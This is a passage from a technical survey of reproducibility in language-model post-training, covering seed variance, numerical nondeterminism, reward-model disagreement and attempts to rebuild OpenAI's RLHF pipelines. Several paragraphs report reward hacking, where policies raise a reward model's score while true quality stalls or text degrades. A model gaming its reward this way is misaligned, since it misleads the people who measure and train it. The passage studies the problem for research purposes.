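Three other studies reran training with new seeds and measured behaviour instead of mathematical performance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports a harmfulness score, the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled, for a 1-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning without preference data. After four passes through the training data, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds.

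Some of that gap may come from testing rather than training, because the tests behind this extreme case appear to have sampled answers at random. With 440 requests and a score near 0.77, random sampling alone could give a standard deviation of up to 0.02, and five scores with that much noise would typically span about 0.05. The experiment shows how far apart two reported safety scores can be, but it does not isolate the effect of the training seed.

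*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* offers a better look at preference-based training. The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey questions that most Democrats answer differently from most Republicans. They varied the share of Democratic answers in the data from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. Their agreement score was the share of the trained model's answers that matched the Democratic majority's, counting only answers that matched either party's majority.

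The researchers repeated everything with three seeds, along five training paths. The table gives the typical standard deviation between seeds, in percentage points of agreement. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards.

| Training path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
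| Supervised, then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Supervised, DPO, GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Only the three paths that include DPO are preference-based. The supervised-then-GRPO path trains on rewards instead of preference pairs. Adding DPO straight after supervised fine-tuning reduced the spread in all three models. Adding GRPO at that point instead raised it sharply in two of them, perhaps because GRPO samples new answers during training. But the spread for DPO after GRPO (last row) ranges from 1.8 to 7.6 points across the models, so a laboratory can't apply that path's seed noise from one model to another.

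By the rule from ring trials, two runs from one laboratory should rarely differ by more than 2.8 standard deviations, which is about 3 points for the steadiest combination in the table and 21 for the least steady. Variation between seeds can make a ranking of similar models meaningless without hiding a large effect. All three seeds reproduced the study's main pattern, in which the models exaggerated whatever political imbalance was in the data. In one supervised Llama run, data with 60% Democratic answers produced 72% agreement.

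The third experiment is a small preference-based pilot. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, asked whether DPO works better on prompts where several automatic judges disagree about the answers. With each of three seeds, they trained one model on such prompts and one on randomly chosen prompts. A separate judge model scored the results on 120 test prompts. The models trained on disagreement prompts scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 on the judge's scale.

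All three differences are positive, but the 95% interval for their average runs from −0.023 to 0.069. Afrin and Shihab also used an exact test, which calculates how often randomly assigning plus and minus signs to the differences would give a result at least this extreme. With three seeds there are only eight patterns of signs, so even three large positive differences give a two-sided p-value of 0.25. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six seeds.

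Afrin and Shihab do not treat the 120 prompts as independent observations in their main analysis, because every prompt in a run tests the same trained model. An unlucky data order that made the model worse could lower all 120 scores at once. Counting each prompt separately would therefore make the sample look far bigger than it is.

### Is training or testing the noisier part?

Two studies from 2026 seem to point in opposite directions, though neither used preference data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek through supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate the sampling error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points and describe the training noise as about twice as large.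 The 7.7-point gap between their best and worst runs was bigger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured in single runs, so they withdrew five conclusions.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model for software and terminal tasks. Their paper, *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, reports run-to-run variation of 2.0 points in the average over three benchmarks, compared with a 7.6-point range between training datasets. Testing could explain much of the run-to-run variation because the models sample their actions at random. The standard errors reported for the separate benchmarks imply a standard error of about 0.9 points for the average. From that error alone, two equally good models would typically score 1 point apart, and the best and worst of three would score 1.5 points apart.

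The results are easier to reconcile once "test noise" has a definite meaning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used greedy decoding and gave every model the same questions. Their sampling error describes what might happen with a different set of questions, so it contributes nothing to the gap between their three runs. Raoof and colleagues tested agents whose actions change from one attempt to the next, and that randomness goes straight into the gap between runs. In a simple model, the variance between the scores of different runs is

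$$\sigma_{\text{observed}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{training}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{retest}}^2}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of times the laboratory tests each model. Greedy decoding makes the second term close to zero. Testing agents on about 100 tasks can make it the larger term.

The Greek result also depends heavily on one bad run, as the other two differ by only 0.2 points. In the bad run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. Three runs are too few to show whether this was a rare collapse or ordinary variation, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval for the standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Although the seed had a large effect on accuracy, it hardly changed the behaviour that the training was meant to instil. All three models reasoned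 in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

A laboratory can separate training noise from evaluation noise by testing each trained model several times. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026), which trains a DPO variant on graded scores for reasoning, plots win rates with error bars that cover variation "across evaluation batches and runs". Because these bars combine the two kinds of noise, a reader can't tell from them how much a new training run is likely to differ from the published curve.

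### Different results from the same seed

Two runs with the same seed can still give different results, because computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. Language models often use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

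Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel. If the pieces finish in a different order, the rounding can change. Software usually keeps running totals in a more precise format, which makes these differences much smaller but does not remove them. Over thousands of training updates, a tiny difference in one weight can grow until the models from two otherwise identical training runs give different answers.

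Batch size can have a similar effect. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, often divide up a sum differently depending on how many prompts they process together. A prompt may therefore get slightly different token probabilities when it shares a batch with 31 others than when it runs alone. This is usually harmless, but if two possible next tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order. Everything the model writes after that point may then differ, even with greedy decoding.

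Reinforcement learning adds a mismatch between two pieces of software. OXRL, like many frameworks, generates answers with a fast program (vLLM) and updates the weights with another (DeepSpeed). The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text under the same weights. PPO and related methods use the ratio of new to old probabilities to set the size of each update, so the mismatch can look like a real change in the policy. Suppose one program gives each token a probability of 0.500 and the other 0.499. The ratio for one token is only 1.002, but over a 500-token answer it compounds to about 2.7. This is close to a worst case, because real discrepancies go in both directions and partly cancel. DPO avoids the problem because it generates no answers during training.

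The sampler fault in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* froze the data order, so the runs were in effect repeats under one seed and can be used to measure numerical noise. Most repeats, each run on a single H100 processor, gave exactly the same score, so rounding differences are avoidable when the hardware, software and batch size stay fixed. The one exception among the main runs was IPO on the smallest model, where two runs scored 34.65% and the third 34.19%, a difference of six problems out of 1,319. Li doesn't identify the cause, and numerical noise is only one possible explanation.

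Conditions will rarely match closely between laboratories, and a different software version may even turn the same seed into a different data order. It therefore makes more sense to vary the seed across repeated runs than to have every laboratory copy the same one.

### How many seeds a two-point difference needs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the standard formula for the number of runs per method:

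$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the true difference the laboratory wants to detect. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% threshold. The value of $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90% power, where 90% power means the experiment would detect a true difference of $\Delta$ nine times in ten.

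For a difference of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives $2 \times (3.24 \times 1/2)^2 = 5.2$, so each method needs six seeds. Doubling the standard deviation multiplies the answer by four:

| Standard deviation between seeds | Seeds per method, 80% power | Seeds per method, 90% power | 90% power, corrected for 19 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 points | 16 | 21 | 37 |

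These numbers are slightly too low because the formula assumes that the laboratory already knows the standard deviation. Estimating it from the same runs requires one or two more seeds per method in the smaller cases. The formula also assumes roughly normal scores, so it would be unreliable for a recipe that occasionally collapses.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If a laboratory uses the same seed and data order for both methods, some of the random variation may affect both scores equally and cancel when it subtracts one from the other. The formula for pairs drops the factor of 2 and uses the standard deviation of the differences, which was about 0.019 in Afrin and Shihab's pilot. They ran three pairs, but detecting an effect as large as their average of 0.023 would take about seven, or a few more after allowing for uncertainty in the standard deviation.

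Repeating training with different seeds has a modest cost for small models. One DPO run in Li's experiments took about 20 minutes at 1.5 billion parameters and six hours at 7 billion, on one processor that cost about $3 an hour. Comparing two methods with 21 seeds each would cost about $42 at the smaller size and $756 at the larger, excluding the cost of testing.

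## Experiments that swap the reward model

When a laboratory retrains a policy with new seeds, it usually keeps the same reward model. But reward models also vary between training runs, so a second laboratory that trains its own on the same preference data will get a different one. Laboratories usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on pairs from the same dataset that were held out of training. Two reward models can be equally accurate on these pairs and still produce different policies.

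### Why equal accuracy leaves room for disagreement

Machine learning researchers call a training pipeline underspecified when the models it produces do reliably well on held-out data from the same source but vary in performance on other data. Reward models are especially prone to this problem because their preference pairs stay fixed while the policy changes throughout training and starts to produce answers unlike any in the pairs.

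Suppose the more accurate answer in each pair of a dataset is nearly always the longer one. One reward model learns to score accuracy and another learns to score length, and each picks the preferred answer in 95% of held-out pairs. A policy trained against the second model will write long answers, including some that are padded and wrong. The first model would give those answers low scores, but the held-out pairs contain too few of them to reveal the difference between the two models.

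Some differences between reward models are harmless. Because only score differences count in the Bradley-Terry formula, any reward model $r$ fits the data exactly as well as

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

where $C(x)$ can be any number and can change from prompt to prompt. The preference data cannot determine it. Here is an invented example with two laboratories:

| Answer | Score in laboratory A | Score in laboratory B |
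|---|---|---|
| Poem, better answer | 3 | 8 |
| Poem, worse answer | 1 | 6 |
| Tax question, better answer | 4 | 2 |
| Tax question, worse answer | 3 | 1 |

Both reward models give an 88% chance that a judge prefers the better poem and a 73% chance that a judge prefers the better tax answer. B's model scores 1.5 points higher on average, and only A's model scores the better tax answer above the better poem, but these differences carry no information about preferences.

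In theory, the constant doesn't affect the policy either. In the exact solution for the trained policy, adding $C(x)$ multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, and the rescaling term $Z(x)$ removes it again. The constant does cause trouble when someone combines scores from several reward models, because the median or minimum then depends on arbitrary offsets. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small penalty to the loss for each pair:

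$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive number. The penalty pulls the two scores in a pair towards opposite sides of zero. Both laboratories' poem scores would move towards 1 and −1, making their raw scores comparable.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues also ran the first experiment on this question. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), with five seeds at each size. The seed determined the initial weights and which part of a large web corpus the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

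Two of the tasks used human preference pairs, one for summaries of Reddit posts and the other for replies from a helpful assistant. The third task was to write summaries faithful to their source, and its reward models learned from a general dataset that labels whether one statement follows from another. Held-out accuracy barely varied among reward models of the same size trained for the same task. On Reddit summaries, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Only one of the nine combinations of task and size had a standard deviation above one point.

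The models disagreed much more when they had to choose among new answers. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. On both preference tasks and at every size, two reward models from different pretraining seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. (Two models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time, so they still had a good deal in common.)

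Reward models that shared a pretraining run gave each other's choices higher scores than models from other runs did. The gap remained at larger sizes. A laboratory that checks its policy with a second reward model built from the same checkpoint will therefore tend to overestimate how good the policy is.

Reward models also disagreed more as the policy trained. Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower when the two models came from different pretraining runs. The policy was moving towards answers that scored well under one particular reward model.

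A laboratory that trains five reward models from one base checkpoint measures only the part of the spread that comes from fine-tuning. All five models share the same pretraining, so its influence is part of what a ring trial calls the laboratory effect, which one laboratory can't measure alone. Even this experiment, which had several pretraining runs, probably understates the difference between real laboratories, because all the runs used the same architecture, corpus and code.

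### What ensembles repaired

An obvious remedy is to score each answer with several reward models and combine the results. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five, either from five pretraining runs or from five fine-tuning runs on one pretrained model. With the largest models and simple averaging, best-of-$n$ answers on the Reddit task beat those of the supervised starting model at these rates:

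| Reward signal | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3 |
| Ensemble from one pretraining run | 87.3 |
| Ensemble from five pretraining runs | 90.0 |

The ensembles from different pretraining runs also reached higher win rates in reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. But these win rates came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it can make the same errors as the models it grades. When a separate language model judged the answers, ensembles still helped, but there were more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

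Averaging the reward models in an ensemble cannot remove an error that all of them make. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the preference data and were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Summaries on the Reddit task doubled in length, while training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. Far from the training data, all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction, so the ensemble gave no sign of uncertainty.

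Several laboratories could train separate reward models and obtain similar policies that all share a fault. Eisenstein and colleagues measured whether ensembles of reward models improve a policy, not whether two laboratories using different ensembles would get more similar policies. Averaging the rewards within each ensemble should make the policies more similar, but only by reducing errors that vary from one reward model to the next.

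### Ten scores for one answer

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2026) used a method that needs less compute. They trained one reward model from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 50,000 preference pairs, then froze everything except the output layer. They trained ten output layers, or heads, on the frozen base. Each head turns the same internal representation of an answer into a score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses the same design.

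Both papers call the heads independently trained reward models, which overstates their independence, since the models share all but 2,048 weights each. The experiment therefore leaves out variation from training the base. On the other hand, some of the spread in raw scores may be left over from the new heads' random initial weights.

The heads scored preferred and rejected answers from four parts of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. The table gives the variance across the ten heads on a scale from 1 to 20:

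| Test set | Raw score of preferred answer (mean variance) | Score difference within the pair (mean variance) | Score difference within the pair (median variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Judged by raw scores, the heads look about equally unreliable everywhere, with a standard deviation of roughly two points. Most of that spread comes from the arbitrary constant each head can add to both answers' scores without changing the difference between them. If each head's errors on the two answers were unrelated and equally large, the variance of the difference would be twice the variance of the raw score. On reasoning it is about a hundredth of that, so each head shifts both scores by almost the same amount. On chat it is a little over a quarter of that, so the heads do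 disagree about how much better one answer is.

Only this second kind of variance can affect the policy, but it does not measure how often the heads would reverse a preference. If one head scores the preferred answer three points above the alternative and another scores it six points above, the gaps differ in size, but both heads rank the answers in the same order.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested how the disagreement affects a policy. They trained 20 heads on one base model and used each head separately as the reward for PPO, with the PPO seed fixed. They used a separate reward model, fitted to human preferences, as a stand-in for the true reward. As the permitted KL divergence grew from 0.5 to 8, the share of runs that ended no better than the starting model rose from about 16% to 38% for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and from about 28% to 64% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen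 policy.

The heads therefore led to different conclusions about whether training had helped at all. These reward models were weak, ranking only 58.6% of held-out pairs correctly, and better ones would presumably do less damage. The exact percentages may also be unreliable, because several don't correspond to a whole number of runs out of the totals in the paper.

### Does a better benchmark score mean a better policy?

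Early evidence suggested that two laboratories could not reliably match their reward models by matching their accuracy on a public benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policy.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 1,865 prompts, most of which had not appeared in earlier tests. In most of its categories, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Scores on it correlated strongly with best-of-$n$ results, but for PPO the benchmark gave only what they call "a helpful signal". Policies could do much worse when their reward model came from a different model family, so choosing the leaderboard's top reward model did not guarantee a good policy.

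Accuracy counts only whether the better answer gets the higher score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. They define reward variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

which is the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy tends to write. If the policy's usual answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, their order may be perfect, but the policy has little to gain from moving between them. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

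To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against six reward models, using the score from a strong reward model as the "true" reward in place of human preferences. One of the six was built to be perfectly accurate but to give the answers nearly equal scores, and training against it raised the true reward more slowly than training against less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the dataset's answers at −0.51. The negative correlation comes partly from including the specially built model, and they do not claim that accuracy is harmful. Over longer training, the less accurate models were more prone to reward hacking, in which the score from the reward model used in training keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

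Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several starting policies, the best reward model changed with the policy. Two laboratories could therefore rank the same reward models differently because they started from different checkpoints.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed in a simplified mathematical setting that a reward model's errors can have different effects. Reinforcement learning raises an answer's log-probability, before rescaling, at a rate proportional to its current probability times its advantage (the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average). If a mediocre answer has probability 0.30 and advantage 0.2, and an excellent one has probability 0.01 and advantage 0.8, the rates are proportional to 0.060 and 0.008. The policy therefore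 moves towards the mediocre answer much faster and may stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score would help the policy avoid it. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

How a laboratory uses the reward model explains some of the mixed evidence. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the reward model only ranks answers that the policy already writes, so its accuracy on those answers is what matters. In *ToolRM* (2025), which concerns models that call software tools, benchmark accuracy had an average correlation of 0.84 with best-of-32 results. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between ordinary accuracy and the policies' results.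 On one of its benchmarks, however, all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

How well a benchmark predicts training results also depends on its subject. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes 17 reward models, each used to train a policy from the same checkpoint. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. But a matching subject is not always enough. The benchmark in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers individual users' tastes, had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with PPO results and 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results, although both were higher than for the two alternatives it was compared with. Papers that introduce a benchmark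 tend to report that it predicts better than the alternatives, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat these comparisons.

Swapping the reward model affects some tests more than others. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model scored about 3% higher on competition mathematics than one trained with a 7-billion-parameter model, but coding results differed by less than 1%. The smaller reward model raised chat scores mainly by making the answers longer. Two laboratories that compared only coding scores might conclude that the reward models were interchangeable.

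### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model can keep some of the leanings of the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had compared the top-scoring words of two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model favoured variations of "Love", while the Llama-based model favoured variations of "Freedom".

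In response to questions about good things, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. This pattern held across 54 versions of the questions. The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before instruction training.

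To rule out differences in data or settings, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same preference pairs, learning rate and number of passes through the data. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training, then stopped closing about a third of the way through. Largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

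This is good evidence that sharing preference data alone does not make reward models interchangeable. It is less clear how much the difference would matter in practice, because the tests used one-word answers and Christian and colleagues did not train policies against their reward models to see whether the leanings carried over. They also kept the seeds fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how much two Llama-based reward models would differ, although the gap did appear with two separate datasets.

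### What a laboratory would have to share

These experiments suggest how much variation remains at each level of sharing:

| What the laboratories share | What can still differ in the reward model |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Leanings of the base model, effects of its pretraining run, fine-tuning seed, code and settings |
| Preference data and base checkpoint | Fine-tuning seed, code and settings |
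| Trained reward model | Only how each laboratory runs it, such as how it formats prompts or rescales scores |

To check someone else's claim about a policy-training method, a laboratory needs the trained reward model, not just a description of the data and a benchmark score. It also needs the policy's starting checkpoint, since the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

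Laboratories that share a reward model also share its faults. If it gives higher scores to lists, all the policies may produce many lists, and their agreement will not show whether people like lists. To test whether a recipe gives stable results from the preference data onwards, each laboratory should train its own reward model from a common base checkpoint. Laboratories should share only the data if they want to test whether the result holds across base models.

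DPO needs no separate reward model, so laboratories have fewer choices to match. If they share the preference pairs and the starting checkpoint, they have everything that a reward model would otherwise supply.

Laboratories that train their own reward models can compare them before training any policies. They should have each reward model score the same answers, preferably ones written by already trained policies, and compare the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained T5 checkpoints, and Christian and colleagues have released the reward models from their controlled experiments. A laboratory could use these for a small trial without a large computing budget, because none has more than about 3 billion parameters.

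## Attempts to rebuild a published pipeline

Laboratories that share a starting checkpoint and preference data still have to turn a written method into working code. The best accounts of how this goes wrong come from people who rebuilt a pipeline and recorded each obstacle. These accounts describe individual attempts in detail but don't show how common each problem is.

### OpenAI's 2019 code

In 2019 OpenAI published code that used human preferences to train GPT-2 to continue text in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Four years later, Huang and colleagues rewrote it in PyTorch, a newer machine learning library, and described the work in a blog post. They ran OpenAI's original program alongside their own and tried to make the learning curves match. This is a stricter test than comparing final scores, because two programs can reach similar scores even if their learning curves differ.

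Even running the original code was difficult. Part of OpenAI's data was missing or corrupt, so the team substituted similar public datasets. The code also needed eight V100 GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each, which only Amazon rented out, at $31 an hour.

The new program changed the policy too fast when it used PyTorch's standard optimizer. To find out why, the team recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from a run of the original program and trained the new one on them. Because both programs used identical data, any remaining difference had to come from how they updated the weights. Early in training, the KL divergence was about six times as large in the PyTorch version.

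The cause was Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each weight update. Adam divides each step by $\sqrt{v_t}$, a measure of how large recent gradients have been, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. Both PyTorch and TensorFlow, the library OpenAI had used, call this constant epsilon, but they add it at different points in the calculation. With the rest of the formula arranged identically, the denominators are:

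$$\text{TensorFlow: } \sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{PyTorch: } \sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}$$

Here $t$ counts the updates so far and $\beta_2$ is usually 0.999. At the first update, the extra factor is about 0.03, so PyTorch's constant is about 3% of TensorFlow's. A smaller denominator means a larger step, especially where gradients are small. The factor approaches 1 over a few thousand updates. The same value of epsilon can therefore have different effects in the two programs, even though a table of settings would show no difference.

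When the team wrote a version of Adam that followed TensorFlow's formula, the early KL divergence matched the original to within about 1%. Switching between this version and PyTorch's made little difference to the performance of the smallest GPT-2 model. With the largest model, PyTorch's version made KL divergence spike, reaching 17.5 in one run. A laboratory that checked its code only on the small model could have missed the problem.

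The team did not try to reproduce the summarisation results from the same OpenAI project. A run took almost four days, or about $3,000 at Amazon's price. Training was also brittle. The reward went up, but the policy did not learn to copy relevant sentences from the text as OpenAI's had.

### OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce a later OpenAI paper on training models to write short summaries of Reddit posts. They used Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained the models on 116,722 summaries written by people, then trained reward models on 92,858 preference pairs and ran PPO for a million sampled summaries. They repeated the training with four seeds.

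OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate separately at each stage. Huang and colleagues used a rate of 0.000003 for every stage and model size. This may have reduced performance somewhat, but it means a second laboratory does not have to search for a learning rate.

Several of the 25 details that Huang and colleagues list concern how an answer ends. A reward model produces a number at every token, but its training covers only the number at the end token. The others are meaningless and almost always negative. In one example, the end token scored 0.65 and an earlier token scored −7.04. A policy that never ends its answers therefore gets no valid score. One precaution is to use separate tokens for padding and for the end of an answer, so that the policy is trained to stop. Another is to give any summary without an end token a fixed score of −1. Huang and colleagues inferred the second rule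 from OpenAI's earlier work and from its released model, whose summaries always stopped within 48 tokens.

The fixed penalty makes the reward model's average score matter, although in theory adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A score of −1 is a harsh penalty if finished summaries typically score 4, but a bonus if they typically score −5. The team therefore followed OpenAI in shifting the scores so that the human summaries averaged zero. Even then, −1 isn't always a penalty, because their largest reward model gave −3.4 to one finished summary from a supervised model.

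Other details affect what the models read and how PPO updates them:

- **Truncation.** Prompts may have at most 512 tokens. Dropping the last paragraph of an overlong post, as OpenAI's code does, took one prompt from 519 tokens to 449. A plain cut at the limit could remove the "TL;DR:" cue that tells the model to start summarising.
- **Dropout.** This common technique disables random parts of a network during training. PPO's ratio of new to old token probabilities should be exactly 1 before the first update. With dropout on, two passes through an unchanged model give different probabilities. The ratio then moves away from 1, PPO may cut off updates for no good reason, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. The team switched dropout off.
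- **The value model.** PPO trains a second model to predict the final reward from a partly written answer, and the policy learns from the gap between prediction and outcome. The team started this value model from the reward model's weights, so that its predictions would be useful from the beginning.
- **Reward whitening.** This optional step rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. The team trained models with and without it. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and had a lower win rate, but summaries of similar length did about equally well. The lower win rate may therefore reflect the judge's taste for longer summaries.

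OpenAI's paper and code describe the reward model's initial weights differently, but the difference may be only in notation. For a model of width $d$, the paper gives the distribution as $\mathcal{N}(0,\, 1/(d+1))$, while the code uses a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. Huang and colleagues call the paper's formula a typo, but statisticians often write the variance as the second parameter, and a variance of $1/(d+1)$ is equivalent to the code's standard deviation. Huang and colleagues don't report whether misreading the formula would change the trained model.

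### Did the rebuild succeed?

The rebuild reproduced OpenAI's finding that larger models produce better summaries. GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. However, the win rates can't show whether the two pipelines are equivalent, because the base models were different and the judge was a language model.

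Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed even though they did better than the others on the training objective. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85, which reduced their reward by 2.5 and 4.25 points at the team's KL coefficient of 0.05, but the reward model's scores rose by more than that. GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the human ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the text had no spaces between words. A laboratory that tried only one of these seeds, or looked only at the training curve, would have reached the wrong conclusion about the recipe.

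The smallest reward model may have contributed. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on about 40% of preference pairs, which is worse than guessing, while the two larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%.

A reward model's measured accuracy also depended heavily on which annotations the team tested it on. OpenAI had collected its preference data in numbered batches. The smallest model's accuracy ranged from 0.51, about chance, on one batch to 0.77 on another, and the largest model's ranged from 0.63 to 0.77. On any one batch, accuracy varied much less between seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.03 or less. Two laboratories could therefore report very different accuracies for the same reward model if they tested it on different batches. OpenAI has documented little about how the batches differ.

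Poor documentation may also explain an odd result. The data include a confidence rating from 1 to 9 for each judgement. The largest reward model was 77% accurate at confidence 9, but 80% accurate at confidence 1 and below 60% at 4 and 6. Huang and colleagues had no explanation for the high accuracy at the bottom of the scale. Most likely, 1 and 9 both mean certainty that one or the other summary is better, and 5 is the neutral midpoint. The lack of an entry for 5 in their table is consistent with this.

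### The same settings in different libraries

Many laboratories now train with a ready-made library, such as TRL from Hugging Face, verl from ByteDance or the independent OpenRLHF. Li's comparison of DPO variants used only OXRL, so it can't show whether the choice of library matters. To test this directly, a laboratory could run one configuration in several libraries, with several seeds in each, and compare the trained models.

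Some published comparisons of training libraries measure their speed, not whether they would produce the same model. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites a test on identical hardware and settings in which OpenRLHF took 1,657 seconds for one pass through a set of mathematics problems and TRL took 5,189. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that verl processed text 2.0 to 2.5 times as fast as TRL under comparable settings.

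"The same configuration" is also hard to define. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traced the reinforcement learning options in seven libraries through their full histories and counted 426 additions, removals and changes of default. The libraries also use different names for the same option. For example, a setting that loosens one of PPO's limits is called `clip_ratio_high` in verl and `epsilon_high` in TRL. TRL sets the KL penalty to zero by default, so when a paper reports "default settings", the model may have been trained without the penalty.

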